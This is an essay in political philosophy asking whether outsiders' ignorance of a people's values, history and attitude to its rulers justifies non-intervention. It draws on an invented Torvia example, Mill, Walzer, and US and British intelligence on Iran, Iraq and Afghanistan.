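# Outsiders' ignorance of a community's internal life as a ground for non-intervention

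## What does it mean to say that outsiders know too little to intervene?

Non-intervention is the principle that outsiders, especially foreign states, should keep out of the internal affairs of other political communities. Its defenders argue that wars kill people and often fail, that governments sending armies abroad to help others tend to serve their own interests, and that a people may have a claim to run its own affairs even when it runs them badly. They also argue that foreigners understand too little about another people's values, history and attitude to its rulers to be justified in changing its government by force. Versions of this last argument appear in the English philosopher John Stuart Mill's essay *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859) and the American political theorist Michael Walzer's *The Moral Standing of States* (1980).

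Torvia, an invented example, is a small mountain country ruled by a general who seized power twenty years ago. His police hold about two thousand people without trial, the only legal newspaper prints what the ministry sends it, and a council of elders from eleven old families appoints every judge. There have been no massacres. Lorne, a richer, democratic country across the border, has an army that could take the Torvian capital in a week, and its cabinet is debating whether to remove the general and hold elections. The cabinet has embassy reports, satellite photographs and the testimony of a few hundred exiles to guide its decision.

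Philosophers call a situation like Torvia's "ordinary oppression", to distinguish it from genocide and other mass atrocities. Massimo Renzo's *Revolution and Intervention* gives Egypt after the 2013 military coup as a real example. The regime imprisoned tens of thousands of people, often without charge, and its courts sentenced hundreds to death after mass trials. Yet many people who would accept an Egyptian uprising would reject a foreign invasion. Massacre is different, partly because outsiders need so little local knowledge to judge it. As Walzer remarks, foreigners can always assume that the victims of murder, slavery and mass expulsion condemn what is happening to them. They can assume much less about what Torvians think of the council of elders.

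### The terms

Intervention here means coercive interference by an outsider in a political community's internal affairs, with military force as the central case. "Coercive" is meant broadly, and Jeff McMahan's *Intervention and Collective Self-Determination* (1996) counts three methods. If Lorne threatens to invade unless the general resigns, that is coercion in the strict sense, because the general still has a choice. If Lorne bombs the state radio transmitter, the general has no choice about going off the air, and McMahan calls this compulsion. Secretly bribing Torvian officials is manipulation. Each counts as intervention, even if it fails, when Lorne's purpose is to change what the Torvian state does or to prevent a change. Fighting off a Torvian attack is not intervention.

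Persuasion falls outside the definition. Lucia Rafanelli, in *Climate Activism Across Borders*, ranks foreign influence by how much control it gives the foreigner. Argument and publicity give none, so they rank lowest. Trade deals with political conditions rank higher, followed by emergency loans that a desperate country cannot refuse. Total control ranks highest, and military force is its clearest example. The argument from ignorance is strongest near the top of that scale, because Torvians can throw away a Lornish pamphlet full of mistakes about Torvia but cannot do the same with an occupying army.

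Humanitarian intervention is a narrower idea. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Armed Humanitarian Intervention* defines it as military force used to protect people from grave abuse by their own government, without that government's consent, and excludes regime change as a purpose. Lorne's plan is therefore an intervention, but it is not humanitarian by that definition, even if his motive is kind.

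International law already forbids what Lorne has in mind. In Resolution 2625 of 1970, the UN General Assembly declared that no state may intervene in another "for any reason whatever" and that every state has "an inalienable right to choose its political, economic ...". The prohibition rests on that right and makes no exception for well-informed neighbours. The argument from outsiders' ignorance is a moral one, and it would bear on Lorne's decision even without the resolution.

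Self-determination is a people's shaping of its own political institutions through its own political process. McMahan distinguishes three uses of the word, which are having a state of one's own, controlling the matters most essential to the group's life, and having a government in which all members can take part. McMahan treats the second, internal control, as the core. By that standard Torvia is self-determining to a fair degree, because the few people who rule it are Torvians. This view matches a common attitude, though it may sound perverse. McMahan cites a character in Graham Greene's novel *The Comedians*, a committed opponent of the Haitian dictator François "Papa Doc" Duvalier, who thinks he might fight for Duvalier if the US Marines landed, because Duvalier is at least Haitian. Renzo is less willing to find self-determination under a dictatorship, arguing that a community exercises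 it only when its members are free enough to deliberate and act together, and that severe repression can destroy that freedom.

Legitimacy is a government's moral standing to rule. It raises the questions of whether the general has a right to rule Torvians and whether Torvia has a right that Lorne stay out. Andrew Altman and Christopher Wellman, whom Renzo quotes, hold that the same threshold settles both, so a regime that loses its right to rule also loses its right against invasion. Renzo replies that the right to self-determination belongs to the people, not the state, so the Torvians might have a complaint against an invasion even if the general has none. Walzer separates the two questions in another way, through what may be called a presumption of legitimacy. He holds that foreigners must treat a state as fitting its people until the absence of fit is "radically apparent". "Fit" here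 means the degree to which a government represents the political life of its people.

### The argument in steps

With these terms in place, the argument from ignorance runs as follows.

1. An intervention is permissible only if certain facts hold about the people who will live with its results.
2. Outsiders cannot establish that those facts hold.
3. Nobody may use force against a political community on the strength of facts that he or she cannot establish.
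4. Therefore outsiders must not intervene.

People who make the argument usually leave out step 3, but the conclusion does not follow without it. Steps 1 and 2 show only that Lorne's cabinet cannot tell whether it is permitted to invade, not that it is forbidden to. A surgeon who is unsure whether a patient has appendicitis sometimes operates anyway, because waiting is also dangerous. Anyone who wants a ban on intervention has to explain why doubt should count so heavily in favor of staying out, given that two thousand Torvians are in prison while the cabinet hesitates.

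Much also depends on what "establish" means. If it means something close to "prove", step 2 is easy to accept, since foreign ministries almost never have proof of anything about a population. But step 3 would then rule out many decisions that people normally regard as responsible. If "establish" means only "have good reason to believe", step 3 looks reasonable but step 2 becomes open to dispute, because a diligent ministry might sometimes have good reason to believe that most Torvians want the general gone.

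Not everyone has accepted step 2. Beitz, in *The Moral Standing of States Revisited* (2009), recalls that the eighteenth-century jurist Emer de Vattel thought a state might be justified in helping an oppressed people that asked for help. Vattel held that the request itself showed that the state's unity had dissolved, and that the state had therefore lost its right against interference. On this view, foreigners don't need to know a country well before they intervene, as long as its people have asked for help. The difficulty is that those who ask may not speak for everyone else. If forty exiled Torvian officers ask Lorne for an army, the cabinet learns what those officers want, but not whether other Torvians want the same.

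### What outsiders may not know

Step 1 refers to "certain facts", and writers on the subject have at least three kinds in mind. The distinction matters because an outsider could know one kind and be quite wrong about another.

First, outsiders may not know what the people value. Lorne's diplomats see a council of old families choosing judges and assume that Torvians resent it. They may be right, but it may also be that most Torvians think judges should come from families with a reputation to lose, and would find Lornish judicial elections vulgar and corrupt. Renzo mentions a related worry, that citizens might oppose an intervention because it would disrupt cultural or political practices whose importance outsiders fail to recognise. Outsiders may also not know how much people value something. Lorne may be right that Torvians want a free press but not know how much disorder they would accept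 to get one.

Outsiders may also not know how a community's institutions came about. Suppose that sixty years ago Torvia had a civil war between its valleys, which ended when each of the eleven leading families accepted a seat on the council. Older Torvians know that the clause granting these hereditary seats ended the war, but a Lornish lawyer who reads the constitution may see only a privilege. Walzer describes institutions as "the products of protracted struggles", and someone who did not live through the struggle can easily misjudge what would happen if the clause were removed. Outsiders can learn some of this history from archives, but Walzer doubts that this is enough, because foreigners also lack "direct experience" of the loyalties and resentments that hold a state together.

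Outsiders may also not know whether the people accept their government, even if they know the people's values and history. A Torvian might prize free speech, know exactly how the general came to power, and still prefer the general to anyone likely to follow. The absence of revolt is poor evidence of acceptance. As Walzer points out, people who are free to rebel may decline because they expect to lose, are used to the government, or feel some personal loyalty to its leaders. Lornish diplomats who see only that the streets are quiet can't tell which of these reasons applies. Even someone who rejects the government may not want foreigners to remove it, as Greene's Haitian did not. Whether an intervention needs the agreement of the people it affects (the consent requirement) is a separate question.

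People often confuse these with a fourth unknown, whether an intervention would work. Lorne's generals may not know how many Torvian brigades would surrender, whether a third country would send arms, or who would run the water supply afterwards. Such doubts can be decisive, but they belong to a different objection. The theory of just war, which supplies most of the usual conditions for going to war, lists likelihood of success as a separate requirement, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. McMahan likewise separates the charge that intervention violates self-determination from the charges that it costs too much or does more harm than good. Success can also mean either winning the war or benefiting the people. The army may take the capital in a week and leave Torvians worse off than before. Mill had this possibility in mind when he doubted whether an intervention, "even if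 successful", would be for the people's good.

The two are easy to confuse because a single fact can matter in both ways. Suppose most Torvians would hate the sight of a Lornish uniform. That is evidence that Lorne would face ambushes and strikes, which would lower its chances of success. A British peacekeeping manual cited in Jonathan Parry's *Intervention and Consent* (2025) similarly treats the broad consent of the local population as necessary for any prospect of success. But the hatred may also amount to a refusal, which Lorne ought to respect whatever its chances of success, even if no Torvian would ever fire a shot.

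### Supposing the ignorance away

We can tell which kind of objection someone is making by asking whether it would still hold if the outsider knew every relevant fact. If it would not, it is an epistemic ground, a reason against intervening that depends on what the outsider does not know; otherwise, it is a value ground.

In a small-scale example of Parry's, Angie is unjustly attacking Vicky. Robert, who is walking by, could stop Angie by force, but Vicky, who is competent to decide, tells him not to. Many people think Robert should then hold back. Parry argues that the reason doesn't depend on Vicky knowing anything special about how the rescue would go. She may be a pacifist or want to settle the matter herself, and it is her life. Her objection would stand even if Robert knew everything she knows, so it is a value ground. The objection would be epistemic if Vicky refused only because she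 and Angie were standing on thin ice that Robert had not noticed. Once he knew about the ice and saw that he could stop Angie safely from the bank, Vicky would no longer have a reason to refuse.

Applying the test to Torvia requires assuming that full knowledge would favor invasion: most Torvians reject the general, they would value the institutions that Lorne means to help them build, and the fighting would be short. Someone who still objects to the invasion under these conditions is relying on a value ground. If Lorne's cabinet instead learned that most Torvians are fond of the general, or that the war would kill forty thousand people, it would have an excellent reason not to invade, but that would not show whether ignorance had been the real objection. Walzer uses a similar method to set aside the harm done by force, rather than ignorance, when he imagines a chemical that would painlessly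 turn an entire population into social democrats.

The test is useful partly because people often mix the two grounds in ordinary speech. A Torvian who tells a Lornish journalist "you don't understand us" may mean that Lorne has its facts wrong, that Torvia is none of Lorne's business, or both. The two can be just as hard to separate in scholarly writing. Within a single paragraph, Walzer tells foreigners to presume that a state is legitimate because they do not know enough to judge it, then describes the presumption as "simply the respect that foreigners owe to a historic community". Even if foreigners learned enough to judge the state, they might still owe the community that respect.

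Philosophers disagree about whether the consent of the people matters only as evidence. Renzo reports a view, which McMahan defended in later work, on which it does. On this view, local opposition is a sign that the risks are high or that people will resist, and it has no further weight once the intervener has allowed for those dangers. Renzo thinks it does have further weight, because people who are deciding their common future together have a claim against unwanted interference. As long as interveners are badly informed, both views will often imply that they should stay out.

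For most of the subject's history, the distinction had little practical importance. Foreign ministries knew little about other peoples and had no prospect of learning much more, so opponents of intervention did not have to decide which ground they were relying on. That may be changing. Parry observes that smartphones make it easier to reach oppressed populations directly, despite their governments' efforts to silence them. An AI system could go much further. It might read every court record and radio transcript in Torvia, in all the local dialects, and hold long private conversations with a hundred thousand Torvians, and so come to know far more about the country than anyone in Lorne's foreign ministry does. Lorne's cabinet might use such a system as an adviser, or the system might itself be the outsider with the power to interfere.

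If the case against intervention rests on outsiders' ignorance, it weakens as they learn more, and it might not apply at all to a sufficiently well-informed outsider. A case based on values would apply equally to that outsider and to a cabinet with a few embassy reports. The case from ignorance may also weaken more for some kinds of fact than for others, since a machine can read sixty years of council minutes more easily than it can learn what a frightened person really thinks of the general.

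## What did Mill and Walzer think foreigners could not know?

Mill, in *A Few Words on Non-Intervention*, doubted that a foreign government could tell whether a people would keep a freedom that others had won for it. Walzer, writing more than a century later, doubted that foreigners could tell whether a government fit its people. These questions are separate, because Lorne's cabinet might learn that Torvians despise the general and still not know whether they would defend a parliament against the next general.

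### Mill's test

Mill wanted a "definite and rational test" of when one country may interfere in another, and he found most cases easy. He thought it wrong to help a despot hold down his own subjects, but he thought neighboring countries may insist on a compromise when a civil war has reached a deadlock. He found it harder to decide whether a free country may help a people that has taken up arms against its own rulers to win free institutions. He answered "as a general rule, No", because foreigners can seldom have "anything approaching to assurance" that their help would be for the people's good.

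Even if Lorne's army takes the capital, the general flees and the Torvians elect a parliament, Mill would worry about the next ten years. The new president will control the treasury and the army, and so will every later president. Unless Torvians are ready to resist, one of these presidents will abolish the parliament, or find it more convenient to keep it and ignore it. To know that an invasion would do lasting good, Lorne would have to know how hard Torvians would fight for institutions they have never had.

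Mill thought the only evidence worth much that a people is fit for popular institutions was that enough of them to win the contest "are willing to brave labour and danger for their liberation". He meant this test for nations he called civilized, and excluded the peoples he called barbarous, who in his view had almost no rights as nations. The test is appealing because a desire for freedom is much harder to doubt when people take risks for it. A Torvian who tells a Lornish diplomat that he longs for a free press risks little and may be hoping for a visa, whereas one who prints an illegal newspaper risks years in prison.

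The test is demanding, though, because the rebels must be strong enough to win as well as brave. Suppose a third of Torvians would risk their lives for a free press and the general's artillery crushes them in a fortnight. They have failed the test, even though they clearly value freedom. Mill set the bar so high because he thought a free people must be able to defend its institutions against any force that somebody can raise inside the country, and a rebellion against native rulers tests whether it can. When a foreign army props up the tyrant, the test is no longer fair, and Mill's objection to helping the rebels disappears. His example was Hungary, whose rebels seemed likely to beat Austria in 1849 until Russia sent troops. But this reasoning assumes that the general's artillery will still be there once the general has gone. If the invasion destroyed it, Torvians might need much less strength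 to keep their freedom than they would have needed to win it.

People also brave danger for things other than liberty, as the slaveholders of the American South did in 1861. In his essay on the American Civil War, in *The Collected Works of John Stuart Mill, Volume XXI*, Mill answered English writers who thought the South had a right to leave the Union because it wished to. He replied that people who take up arms have no claim to sympathy until they show a real grievance. Four million slaves had no say in secession, and he doubted that even a majority of white Southerners had supported it at the start anywhere except South Carolina. He also pointed out that terror had accompanied the voting and that some states had not dared to publish the figures. He asked whether Britain would have to recognize the inmates of a prison on the Isle of Wight at once if they seized the island, put some of the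 residents in chain gangs and declared independence.

Mill wrote this confidently from England, relying on newspapers, travelers' books and published letters. He was arguing about sympathy and recognition, which require less certainty than invasion, but he evidently thought a careful foreigner could judge whether a movement had popular support, even during a civil war. However, he thought foreigners could seldom predict whether a people would sustain free institutions.

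### What the struggle produces

Mill thought the struggle for liberty teaches people as well as testing them. He explained this in answering the objection that people can't learn the virtues of free citizens under slavery, so someone has to free them first. Mill said he would accept this if an intervention really gave them freedom, but he thought that liberty "bestowed on them by other hands than their own" would not last. In his view, the feelings that keep a country free have their best chance of growing during a long effort to win freedom, because people become attached to what they have made sacrifices for and learn to put their country's interest above their own.

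Only the first job concerns knowledge. If Lorne could measure with perfect accuracy how much Torvians love liberty, nobody would need to watch Torvians die to find out. A high reading would remove most of Mill's stated reason for staying out, because it would give Lorne the assurance that Mill thought foreigners lacked. If the reading were low, Lorne would know that an invasion was pointless, and also that it would cut short the one process likely to raise the reading. This second objection does not depend on Lorne's ignorance, so it is a value ground in the sense explained earlier, even though it appeals to a result and not to a right. *A Few Words on Mill, Walzer, and Nonintervention* (Doyle, 2009) likewise stresses that the case is about consequences, because peoples can develop the capacity to govern themselves behind secure borders.

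The claim that struggle makes citizens could be false. In a commentary in Urbinati and Zakaras's *J. S. Mill's Political Thought* (2007), Walzer notes that Mill writes as if rebels had to prove that they deserve freedom, but thinks the argument is more about what a stable free government requires. On this reading, creating the politics that makes people free also turns them into citizens who will defend their freedom. Walzer finds the idea attractive but sees an obvious problem, which is that it accounts only for the first generation. The grandchildren of revolutionaries inherit free institutions without risking anything for them. Thomas Jefferson's remedy was a rebellion every twenty years or so. Walzer suspects that Mill would have agreed in substance, though he was too sober to put it so bluntly, and takes him to believe that vigilance and active participation keep a free political culture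 alive.

But if participation can do that for the grandchildren, it isn't clear why it could not do the same for Torvians who vote, sit on juries and run newspapers after a foreign army has left. Mill would presumably reply that they would lose these institutions before they had learned to use them. That may be right, but it is a bold generalization. His claim that "no people ever was and remained free" except by its own determination covers every people in history, which is a little odd given his modesty about what outsiders can know of any one of them.

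### From persons to peoples

In the same year Mill published *On Liberty*, which contains a fuller argument from ignorance on a smaller subject, society's interference with individuals. He argued that for understanding his or her own feelings and circumstances, the most ordinary person has "means of knowledge immeasurably surpassing" anybody else's. Other people have to rely on general presumptions, which may be false. Even when the presumptions are true, people who see a case only from outside will often misapply them. So when the public interferes in purely personal conduct, "the odds are that it interferes wrongly, and in the wrong place". Mill called this the strongest of all the arguments against such interference. But he expected the majority to be right more often than wrong about people's duties to one another, since its members are then judging how some kind of conduct would affect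 themselves.

Mill also complained that the public often consults only its own tastes and makes no attempt to work out what would be good for the people it interferes with. More information would not fix this. Lornish officials could learn everything about the council of elders and still want to abolish it because hereditary privilege offends them.

Mill's argument from a man's knowledge of his own feelings does not extend to a whole people's knowledge of their country. It covers conduct that affects only the person who chooses it, and locking up two thousand other people affects them too. A country also has no single mind with access to its own feelings. Torvians' knowledge of Torvia varies, from what the cells are like to what the ministry's newspaper prints.

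Mill applied his view to a community in one passage, on the Mormons of Utah. An English writer had proposed a "civilizade" to stamp out polygamy there. Mill thought polygamy a backward step and a direct violation of liberty, because it bound women without binding men in return. But he was "not aware that any community has a right to force another to be civilised". His objection held only if the Mormons did not attack other nations and let anyone leave who wished to, and if the victims of the bad law had not asked other communities for help. Critics could still send missionaries. A foreigner would need some local knowledge to check these conditions, but the objection itself concerns who may decide, and Mill held it even though he was confident that he was right about polygamy.

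In the first chapter of *On Liberty*, Mill likewise says that a person's own good "is not a sufficient warrant" for compelling him, and he makes no exception for interferers who know better. Because Mill was a utilitarian, his later chapter on ignorance can be read as giving part of the reason for this rule. If so, the rule might need revising for an interferer who really did know better, but Mill did not state it as provisional.

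In *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861), Mill gave the fullest account of what foreigners cannot know, in a chapter on ruling dependencies such as India. "Foreigners do not feel with the people", he wrote. They can't tell from their own reaction to a law how the population will react. A native of average ability knows "as it were by instinct" what foreigners learn slowly and imperfectly by study. Foreigners depend on local informants for detail, and have trouble knowing whom to trust because the people who seek them out usually want something and because they tend to mistake servility for honesty.

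In the same chapter, Mill gave the example of Bible teaching in India's government schools. Many people in England wanted the schools to offer it to pupils who chose it, or whose parents did. To Europeans this looked perfectly fair. Mill predicted that Indian parents would never believe that a government paid teachers to do something unless it meant to succeed, and that no evidence would persuade them that the lessons were not a scheme for making converts. He also observed that the wrong people get a hearing abroad. Deposed princes and privileged landholders easily found advocates in the British Parliament and press, while the "silent myriads" beneath them found none. The same worry applies to Lorne's few hundred exiles.

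Mill, who had spent his career at the East India Company, treated the ignorance of foreigners as a reason for better-informed foreign rule rather than for leaving India. He concluded that ministers and voters in London should leave the work of governing to trained officials who went out young and made the country their profession. This conclusion rested mainly on his belief that Indians could not yet govern themselves, which few people would now defend. His reasoning still shows a gap in any case against intervention that relies on ignorance alone, because outsiders could answer the objection by studying the community more closely and then intervene.

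### Walzer's presumption

Walzer starts with something else that foreigners cannot know, which is whether a people and its government are united. He calls this union a state, and says foreigners can offer only "speculative denials" that it exists. Lorne's cabinet may say that the general and the Torvians have nothing to do with each other. To justify this claim, it would have to understand why the valleys stopped fighting sixty years ago, what the eleven families have done for the people who dislike them, and why a baker whose brother is in prison still hangs the general's portrait in his shop. Walzer thinks foreigners can form "no concrete judgments" about such things, so their actions must depend, at least at first, on something other than judgment. He proposes that they presume the government fits the community.

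This resembles the presumption of innocence in a criminal trial. A juror need not believe the defendant is innocent, but must treat him as innocent until the prosecution proves him guilty. Walzer likewise asks foreign officials to act *as if* the general's government were legitimate, whatever they think of it.

Walzer then adds a second presumption. Foreigners must assume that if they attacked a state, its citizens would feel bound to resist, and would in fact resist, because they value their own community. Walzer says this expectation "establishes the ban on invasion". Foreigners may hold any opinion about whether the citizens really have a duty to fight. But if nobody comes forward to fight, or everyone surrenders immediately, he thinks the invasion is a lesser crime than aggression or no crime at all. He adds in a footnote that it would be odd to accuse invaders of any crime if a clear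 majority of the people welcomed them.

Critics, among them Charles Beitz, David Luban and Gerald Doppelt, complained that this argument protected tyrants. Walzer answered by distinguishing two kinds of legitimacy. The first concerns whether citizens should obey or rebel, and he thinks it is judged by a single democratic standard, or a narrow range of such standards. If a government is illiberal and undemocratic, its people may rebel, and philosophers may tell them so even if most of them disagree. The second concerns whether foreigners should send an army. Here the standard is pluralist, and the people's opinions, habits and religious convictions all matter because they help to explain why the state has the form it has. A government can fail the first standard and meet the second, which is why, Walzer says, states that are "objectively illegitimate" repeatedly rally their people against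 invaders.

The ignorance Walzer has in mind is therefore quite limited. Lorne's cabinet supposedly can't tell whether the general's tyrannical rule grows out of Torvian life, but Walzer doesn't deny that the cabinet can recognize him as a tyrant. Anyone may argue that the general has no right to rule, and the argument may well be correct, but only Torvians may act on it.

Walzer lets foreigners set the presumption aside only when the lack of fit is "radically apparent". A subject nation in large-scale revolt against an empire meets this standard, and so does a government that massacres, enslaves or expels its own people. In cases of massacre or enslavement, he reverses the presumption and tells foreigners to assume that there is no fit. None of this has happened in Torvia. But "apparent" refers to what foreigners can see, and the general's whole people could detest him while his police suppress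 any protest. The rule would then protect a government with no fit. Walzer would probably accept this. He denies that foreigners can ever look at a tyranny and declare that self-determination has failed, and he cites the revolution in Iran, which came from political currents that nobody had seen.

Walzer does not think an open civil war makes the people's wishes any clearer either. Most citizens, he says, hide if they can, profess support for whichever army holds their district, or try to guess the winner and join early. He concludes that "we have no reliable indices of popular sentiment in time of civil war". An election afterwards would not help an intervener, because the party that Lorne had put in power would certainly win, and nobody could say how it would have done without Lorne's soldiers in the country.

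### How much does Walzer rely on ignorance?

Walzer thinks foreigners can know more than his opening statement suggests. One sign is that he judges popular feeling from a distance himself. On the page before he denies that there are reliable indices, he argues that soldiers and policemen come from families and villages, and will not fight for long unless their cause has some support in society. A long insurrection therefore indicates support for the rebels, and he applies this to the Viet Cong, who he says could not have survived on help from North Vietnam alone. Long resistance to an insurrection likewise indicates support for the government. The two pages are consistent if he means that foreigners can detect some support on each side but cannot measure how much. This is a weaker claim than his denial that reliable indices exist, and it leaves open how much better foreigners might become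 at measuring support.

Walzer is also unsure whether he is asking a factual question. He says he is inclined to doubt that these are "in any simple sense, empirical issues", and then that "at any rate" nobody can resolve them empirically. The second remark would be true of a factual question that is too hard to answer, such as how many Torvians secretly despise the general. The first suggests that even knowing the facts would not settle the matter. Within a few lines he settles on the first view. He says that those who intervene are denying self-determination on principle, because they find it too slow or too costly or dislike where it seems to be heading, rather than making a mistake about the facts.

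Several of Walzer's judgments would stand even if foreigners knew the facts. In the imaginary Algeria where he forbids the Swedes to use their chemical, he stipulates that the harsh religious regime is beyond doubt an Algerian one. Nobody in the example is ignorant of the fit between government and people, so his judgment does not depend on presuming it. He also says that a foreign state may not join a civil war merely because it believes that its favored party would win a free election under ideal conditions. His reason is that foreigners are not entitled to settle the matter for another people by their own principles or beliefs, rather than that the belief might be wrong. And when his critics propose sending armies to enforce rights, he asks why foreign officials, however well-meaning, should be the ones to decide, since rights distribute the authority to make decisions. That question would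 remain even if the officials had perfect information about the country.

This helps explain why he describes the presumption as a form of respect. The presumption of innocence also has two reasons behind it. Jurors need it because they did not see the crime, but many people would also think it disrespectful for the state to treat a citizen as a criminal before convicting him. Walzer seems to hold that foreigners should presume fit for both reasons, and he doesn't say which he would keep if he had to choose.

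Ignorance matters in one part of the argument, the second presumption, because the claim that the Torvians would resist Lorne's army is a prediction and could be false. Walzer concedes that revolutionaries with the "active and visible support of a clear majority" could in principle invite a foreign army in. He thinks this makes no difference in practice, because revolutionaries with that much support no longer need a foreign army, and he reads a request for help as an admission of weakness at home. But this reasoning applies only to a majority that has already risen, not to one that is too frightened to rise and would welcome the Lornish army. Walzer's footnote on welcome implies that invading in that case would hardly be a crime, while his main argument implies that it would take the decision away from the Torvians. They would not yet have won their own fight or worked out with one another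 what should follow it, as the rebels in Nicaragua did before their victory in 1979.

Walzer avoids the conflict by saying that such a welcome is almost certain to occur only in the exceptional cases where he already permits intervention. Like Mill's claim that liberty does not last when foreigners give it to a people, this is a generalization about how peoples behave, and Walzer offers very little evidence for it.

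## How often have outsiders misread a people, and do insiders do better?

Mill and Walzer offered little evidence that foreigners are ignorant, perhaps because they thought it obvious. Some evidence comes from governments that misjudged another country, which occasionally investigate what their officials believed and what they could have found out. The United States did this after the Iranian revolution of 1979 and during its war in Afghanistan, and Britain did it after the invasion of Iraq. In Iran the Americans were backing a ruler rather than removing one, but they still had to judge what Walzer asked about, how well a government fits its people.

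### Iran in 1978

About two years before Mohammad Reza Pahlavi, the Shah of Iran, fled his country, the US State Department's intelligence bureau forecast "relatively clear sailing until at least the mid-1980s". *Intelligence Reporting on the Iranian Revolution* (Byrne, 2019) quotes this forecast along with later, gloomier ones. Lim's *Why The United States Was Caught Off Guard On Iran* reports that as late as August 1978 the CIA judged that Iran was not even in a "prerevolutionary" situation. The Shah left in January 1979, and within a month Ayatollah Ruhollah Khomeini, a cleric who had spent some fifteen years in exile, was in power.

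The CIA's analysis center had John Devlin and the political scientist Robert Jervis examine its performance. In *Analysis of Performance on Iran's Domestic Crisis* (1979), they concluded that the analysts had needed to know "the opinion and intensity of feeling among wider segments of society", but that this information was not available to them. Until the autumn of 1978 US officials had very few contacts with the opposition, partly because, as Byrne explains, Washington had given in to the Shah's demand that it avoid them. They had even less contact with ordinary Iranians. The analysts filled the gap by assuming that most people appreciated the benefits of the Shah's modernization program. They did not know what Khomeini was saying in the recorded messages his supporters passed around the country.

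As a result, they misunderstood why people followed him. They thought he appealed to Iranians who feared that modernization was weakening Islam. In fact he spent much of his time attacking an economic program that helped the rich more than the poor, and he attracted nationalists who saw the Shah as a foreign tyrant.

More information alone might not have corrected the analysts. They expected the opposition to split, and they expected the Shah to use force if the unrest became serious. Almost nothing short of a collapse could have refuted either belief. A united opposition might still split later, and when the Shah held back his troops, the analysts concluded that the unrest was not serious.

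Walzer overstated the case when he cited Iran as a revolution that came from political currents nobody had seen. In a telegram that Byrne collected, the embassy named Khomeini as the movement's symbolic leader and told Washington that Islam was "deeply imbedded" in most Iranians' lives. On January 29, 1978, a daily intelligence summary reported that the Shah's Islamic opponents were in their strongest position since 1963, according to CIE's *U.S. House Report on Iran Intelligence, November 1978*. But much of the embassy's reporting went to Washington in low-priority formats that senior officials seldom read.

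Still, almost nobody concluded from such reports that the Shah would fall. Devlin and Jervis knew of no published article in which an academic or journalist expected him to be gone by early 1979. The people who took the unrest most seriously tended to be those who had long thought him a weak and bad ruler, and Devlin and Jervis suspected that some of them had wrongly predicted his fall before. These critics may have been right in 1978 because they already thought poorly of him rather than because they understood Iranians better than their colleagues did.

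Jervis later discussed the case alongside the mistaken claim that Iraq had active weapons programs in 2002, in his book *Why Intelligence Fails* (2010). A review in Shepherd Express highlights his point that American diplomats and spies have limited language skills and favor English-speaking, Westernized elites. Lorne's embassy has probably made the same mistake, since the Torvians its staff have met will be those who speak Lornish and come to receptions.

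### Iraq and Afghanistan

British officials who planned for the invasion of Iraq were often aware of the gaps in their knowledge. In September 2002 the Foreign Office doubted that the Iraqi bureaucracy could take on a larger role without a radical overhaul. In December one of its papers said that Iraq was reputed to have a well-educated civil service, but added that "we have little first hand evidence of how things work nowadays". If the invaders could not rely on the ministries, they would have to run the country themselves, and military planners called for a detailed study of the regime's administration. *Planning and preparation for a post-Saddam Hussein Iraq, January to March 2003* (2016), from Britain's official Iraq Inquiry, found no indication that anyone filled the gaps. Yet officials seem to have become more confident without learning much. On February 25, 2003, less than a month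 before the invasion, the Foreign Office advised the prime minister, Tony Blair, that "a relatively competent Iraqi civil service" would keep working with changes only at the top.

Some of their uncertainty was about the invaders' own decisions and had little to do with Iraqis. The ruling Ba'ath Party and the civil service were closely intertwined, and London and Washington had not agreed how many party members to remove. Until they did, nobody could say how the ministries would perform, even with perfect knowledge of Iraqi society.

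The British government knew a good deal about the danger of violence before it invaded Iraq. In June 2002 its military planners called the country "potentially fundamentally unstable", and that September Jonathan Powell, Blair's chief of staff, warned of "a terrible bloodletting of revenge" once Saddam Hussein had gone. In February 2003 the government's intelligence committee saw a risk of wider breakdown, though no sign that Shia groups were preparing for all-out civil war. Civil Service World's *Chilcot Iraq report* reports the Iraq Inquiry's finding that "serious disorder", made worse by sectarian differences, followed the invasion. Blair told the inquiry that the aftermath had been hard, and that at the time "of course, we could not know that". The inquiry replied that his conclusions had not required hindsight. Blair was using ignorance to excuse how an intervention had gone, and the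 recorded warnings make that a poor excuse. Mill and Walzer instead use ignorance as a reason not to begin an intervention.

The United States spent twenty years trying to build a whole system of government in Afghanistan. The Special Inspector General for Afghanistan Reconstruction (SIGAR), which Congress created to oversee the spending, reviewed the effort in *What We Need to Learn* (2021). The report drew on more than 760 interviews and concluded that US officials rarely had "even a mediocre understanding" of the environment they were working in.

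Between 2003 and 2015 the US government spent over $1 billion on the rule of law in Afghanistan, about 90 percent of it on a formal legal system. But Afghans took an estimated 80 to 90 percent of their civil disputes to informal community bodies, which worked faster and by rules that most people knew. In Marjah, in Helmand province, the new judicial officials heard five cases in their first year. Sibghatullah, who oversaw US efforts to staff local governments, told SIGAR that Taliban intimidation, which some observers blamed, could not be the reason, because people were still taking disputes openly to the district governor. They had never seen the new courts work and thought the appeals process too slow. The Taliban ran a quick version of the justice that people already understood.

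Some foreigners did see the hold that informal justice had on Afghans, though it seems just the kind of thing Walzer thought a foreigner cannot see. International legal experts were pointing out its neglect by 2007, and by 2009 the State Department was calling traditional dispute resolution a "pillar" of the effort, while giving it a fraction of the money. A former senior aid official said that his colleagues had dismissed the traditional system because it had no relevance to "what we wanted to see in today's Afghanistan". Barnett Rubin, a former State Department adviser, said that competing with the Taliban's courts would have meant allowing sharia, which was politically impossible for the Americans. SIGAR calls this sort of thing "willful disregard" for information, and it is close to Mill's complaint that people who interfere with others consult only their own tastes.

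Other mistakes were more basic, and can be explained without a theory about the inner life of communities. The US designed schools for mountains that cranes could not reach, with roofs too heavy to install without one. The lighter roofs that replaced them could not bear the snow. Planners also put some schools on riverbeds, which they could have avoided by checking a topographic map.

SIGAR nevertheless doubts that officials could have understood Afghan society in enough detail even under the best conditions. A member of General Stanley McChrystal's assessment team said that counterinsurgency required "a level of local knowledge that I don't have about my own hometown". Americans who lacked this knowledge relied on Afghan partners, many of whom had their own interests. One official said the Afghans played his team "all the time". Mill had warned of the same problem with informants in India.

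Step 2 of the argument from ignorance holds that outsiders *cannot* establish the facts that would permit an intervention. Much of the evidence from Iraq and Afghanistan shows only that they did not, because officials failed to ask, did not pass on the answer, or knew the answer and disliked it. The evidence from Iran supports step 2 better, because it is hard to find out how strongly millions of frightened people feel, even for someone who tries. The unwillingness to use information seen in Iraq and Afghanistan may still be a serious reason to distrust interveners, and more information would not make them willing to use it.

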